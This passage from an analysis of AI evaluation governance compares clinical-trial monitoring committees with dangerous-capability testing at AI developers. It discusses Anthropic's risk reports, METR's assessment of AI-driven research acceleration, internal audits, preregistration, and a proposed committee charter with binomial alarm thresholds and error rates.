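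The conflict-of-interest rules resemble those for trial committees. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic also excludes teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers.

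A trial committee advises before the sponsor decides, whereas outside comments on Anthropic's report can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

METR has had the most access inside Anthropic. Its study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. On 15 October, during the study,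 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

METR estimated that the models' capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling, which falls within that interval, so the result is inconclusive, like a score between the alarm and clearance bounds. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. More data would narrow the confidence interval but would not settle which analysis is right.

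Anthropic decided what the public could see of METR's assessment, although METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

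The access was still valuable. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. In the 12-checkpoint example, a delay that long would take up almost the whole training run.

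Internal auditors could work faster because they are already inside the company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's controls work. They favor a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could stay with the internal staff, or with the head of audit alone, and the specialists could work from checked answers and structured questionnaires.

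Audits would be too slow to judge individual checkpoints. Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the baseline, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, long enough for at least four more checkpoints. They warn that checks on a model's abilities go out of date quickly and may be impractical for unreleased models that change often. Audits are better suited to checking whether evaluators followed their plan, recorded every test and reported bad results to the right people.

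The next table compares who advises, who decides and who sees the underlying results.

| Arrangement | Who recommends | Who decides | Who sees the raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Monitoring committee | Sponsor | Committee and independent statistician |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Internal experts before the decision, outside reviewers usually after it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts; outside reviewers get a nearly complete report |
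| METR's assessment | METR, in public | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR where Anthropic agrees |
| Internal audit, as proposed | Head of audit | Management, overseen by the board | Auditors, with limits on outside specialists |

### What is worth copying

The most useful practices of trial committees don't depend on having patients or a control group, so AI developers can use them too. If a developer chooses its rule for acting on test scores after seeing them, nobody can work out how often that rule leads to the wrong decision. Fixing the rule beforehand takes little effort, and it also protects evaluators from pressure to reinterpret a bad result.

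An independent analyst can find mistakes that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence. Confidential review allows such criticism when the evidence is too sensitive to publish.

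Asymmetric boundaries, which raise a first alarm easily but set a strict standard for clearance, may suit model testing even better than drug trials. The Forum says developers may prefer to assess too many models because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

A serious objection, though, is that evaluators often can't say how well a score predicts real danger, whereas a trial usually counts something doctors already agree matters, such as deaths. The Forum says that deciding what performance would make an attack meaningfully easier is one of the hardest parts of an assessment. With no agreed effect size, two careful committees could set thresholds of 15% and 30% for the same tasks. Both could correctly report a 2.5% error rate, even though at least one of the thresholds would be wrong.

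Secrecy is another obstacle. The reviewer's conclusion is hard to check if the company removes the evidence, and outsiders who hold secrets become targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Few people both understand dangerous-capability tests and have no stake in a developer. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of full-time work. Doing the same for five developers four times a year would occupy about eleven people, for only one type of risk. Money may be less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

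These objections are strongest against making a statistical boundary binding, but they don't justify letting the people who train a model also choose the test, analyze its results and decide when to repeat it. A small committee with a narrow job is possible now, even if nobody yet knows exactly where to set the capability threshold.

### Preregistration

Before starting an evaluation, some developers write down how they will run and analyze it. According to the Forum, such a plan may cover the research questions, test procedure, scoring criteria, statistical analysis and format of the results. The plan helps prevent confirmation bias, and helps keep developers from searching the data for a preferred result or changing the criteria once the scores are in. It also gives other people time to criticize the method.

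The Forum argues against preregistration on the grounds that evaluation science is young and evaluators often discover a test's flaws only when they run it. A rigid plan could force them to rely on a result they know is wrong. For instance, if half the tasks turn out to have broken software, evaluators should not count the model's failures on those tasks as evidence of safety.

A trial run on an old checkpoint would catch many of these faults, and the developer can repair the tasks and grader before registering the plan. If someone finds another fault later, the developer can register a correction before looking at the score or, if they have already seen it, report the original and corrected results together. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends similar precautions for human studies, where researchers define protocol violations beforehand,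 with examples, and keep a dated log of every decision about data quality.

Preregistration works less well for open-ended red-teaming, where an expert chooses each step based on the result of the last. A developer can still record in advance how long the expert will work, what would count as a success and who will judge it. Surprising discoveries outside the plan should still count as reasons to investigate, but the developer should not claim that the 2.5% error rate covers them.

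### A charter for the 12-checkpoint example

Before training starts, a developer could adopt a charter that sets up a committee with a statistician, a specialist in the dangerous domain, an expert in elicitation and a member who represents the public. No member would work for the developer or own its shares. A separate analyst would run the tests.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | During training, the committee presumes that each checkpoint's true success rate is at most 20%. Before release, it presumes that the rate is at least 20%. |
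| Looks | The analyst tests twelve checkpoints, evenly spaced by compute. Nobody sees a score until the analyst has graded every task. |
| Error budget | The run has at most a 2.5% chance of any false confirmed alarm, shared equally among the checkpoints. The release test has at most a 1% chance of wrongly clearing the model. |
| Routine test | The checkpoint attempts 200 new tasks. With 48 or more successes, it goes on to the confirmation test. |
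| Confirmation test | The same saved checkpoint attempts 600 new tasks. With 141 or more successes, the alarm is confirmed. |
| Release test | The release candidate attempts 600 new tasks, once. It passes with 97 or fewer successes. |
| Frozen settings | The developer fixes the prompts, tools, token limit, fine-tuning method and grader. Any change needs approval from a committee member who hasn't seen the latest score, and the analyst reruns the previous checkpoint for comparison. |
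| Access to data | The analyst and committee can see every score and answer. The training team learns only whether training may continue. |
| Time limits | The routine test takes at most two days and the confirmation test five more. The committee then has one day to make a recommendation, and the chief executive one day to decide. |
| Decision | A confirmed alarm pauses training. If the chief executive resumes it against the committee's advice, the board and the regulator receive both sides' reasons in writing. |

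Training continues during the routine and confirmation tests, but the developer tightens security as soon as a checkpoint fails the routine test. If every routine alert stopped training for a week, a model exactly at the threshold would lose about eight days of training in an average run. The charter's time limits allow up to nine days for a decision, so it should arrive just before the next checkpoint. A model that gains one point per checkpoint would gain about 0.9 points in those nine days.

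The charter also needs a rule for missed deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed US review under which the government's evaluators could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. The strength of that review would depend on the agency's staffing. Under this charter, training pauses if a deadline passes without an answer. The developer also pays for the tests in advance, so that it can't gain by withholding resources from the committee.

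The developer should not be able to dissolve the committee during a run either. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) notes that the ethics board of Axon, a police technology company, effectively ceased to exist in 2022, after three years.

Before training starts, the analyst simulates the whole plan many times, with different assumptions about the model. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) includes code that does this for clinical trials. One example generates 100,000 simulated trials of 500 observations each and applies the stopping rules after 250 and 500 observations. With 100,000 simulated training runs, the analyst could estimate a false alarm rate near 2% to within about 0.1 percentage points.

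The charter's basic error rates can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The table assumes that tasks are independent and that there are enough new ones for every confirmation test.

| True success rate during the run | At least one confirmation test | False confirmed alarm | Correct confirmed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% throughout | 22% | less than 0.1% | none possible |
| 20% throughout | 70% | 2.2% | none possible |
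| 22% throughout | 98% | none possible | 49% |
| Rises from 14% to 25% | 95% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 14%, then 28% at the last checkpoint | 91% | less than 0.1% | 91% |

In the rising example, Bonferroni with only the routine tasks caught the crossing 28% of the time, so the confirmation test makes a large difference. The plan still misses about half the runs in which the model stays at 22%. If the committee thinks a model at 22% is dangerous enough to matter, it needs larger tests or a lower threshold. The release test is strict but usable because it passes a model at 12% almost every time and one at 15% about 80% of the time.

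The plan needs many tasks, 4,800 in all. The routine tests take 2,400, the release test takes 600, and another 1,800 are held in reserve for confirmation. The reserve is three sets of 600, which would usually be enough for a model at the threshold, since it needs a fourth set only about 2% of the time. Using the same 200 routine tasks at every checkpoint would save 2,200 tasks without breaking the 2.5% limit, because every confirmation test would still use new tasks. However, if attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, this reuse would lower the chance of catching the rising model from 75% to about 69%.

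The simulations should also include weak prompts and related tasks. If a model that could score 28% scores only 22% with the evaluators' prompts, the chance of a confirmed alarm at any one checkpoint falls from 91% to 5%. If hidden groups of related tasks increased the standard error as much as they did in Miller's MGSM example, a model at the threshold would set off a false confirmed alarm in about 32% of runs instead of 2.2%. The analyst should estimate the grouping from old checkpoints and raise both alarm counts until the simulated false alarm rate is below 2.5%. If the counts become too high to catch the models the committee cares about, the developer needs more independent tasks before it starts training.
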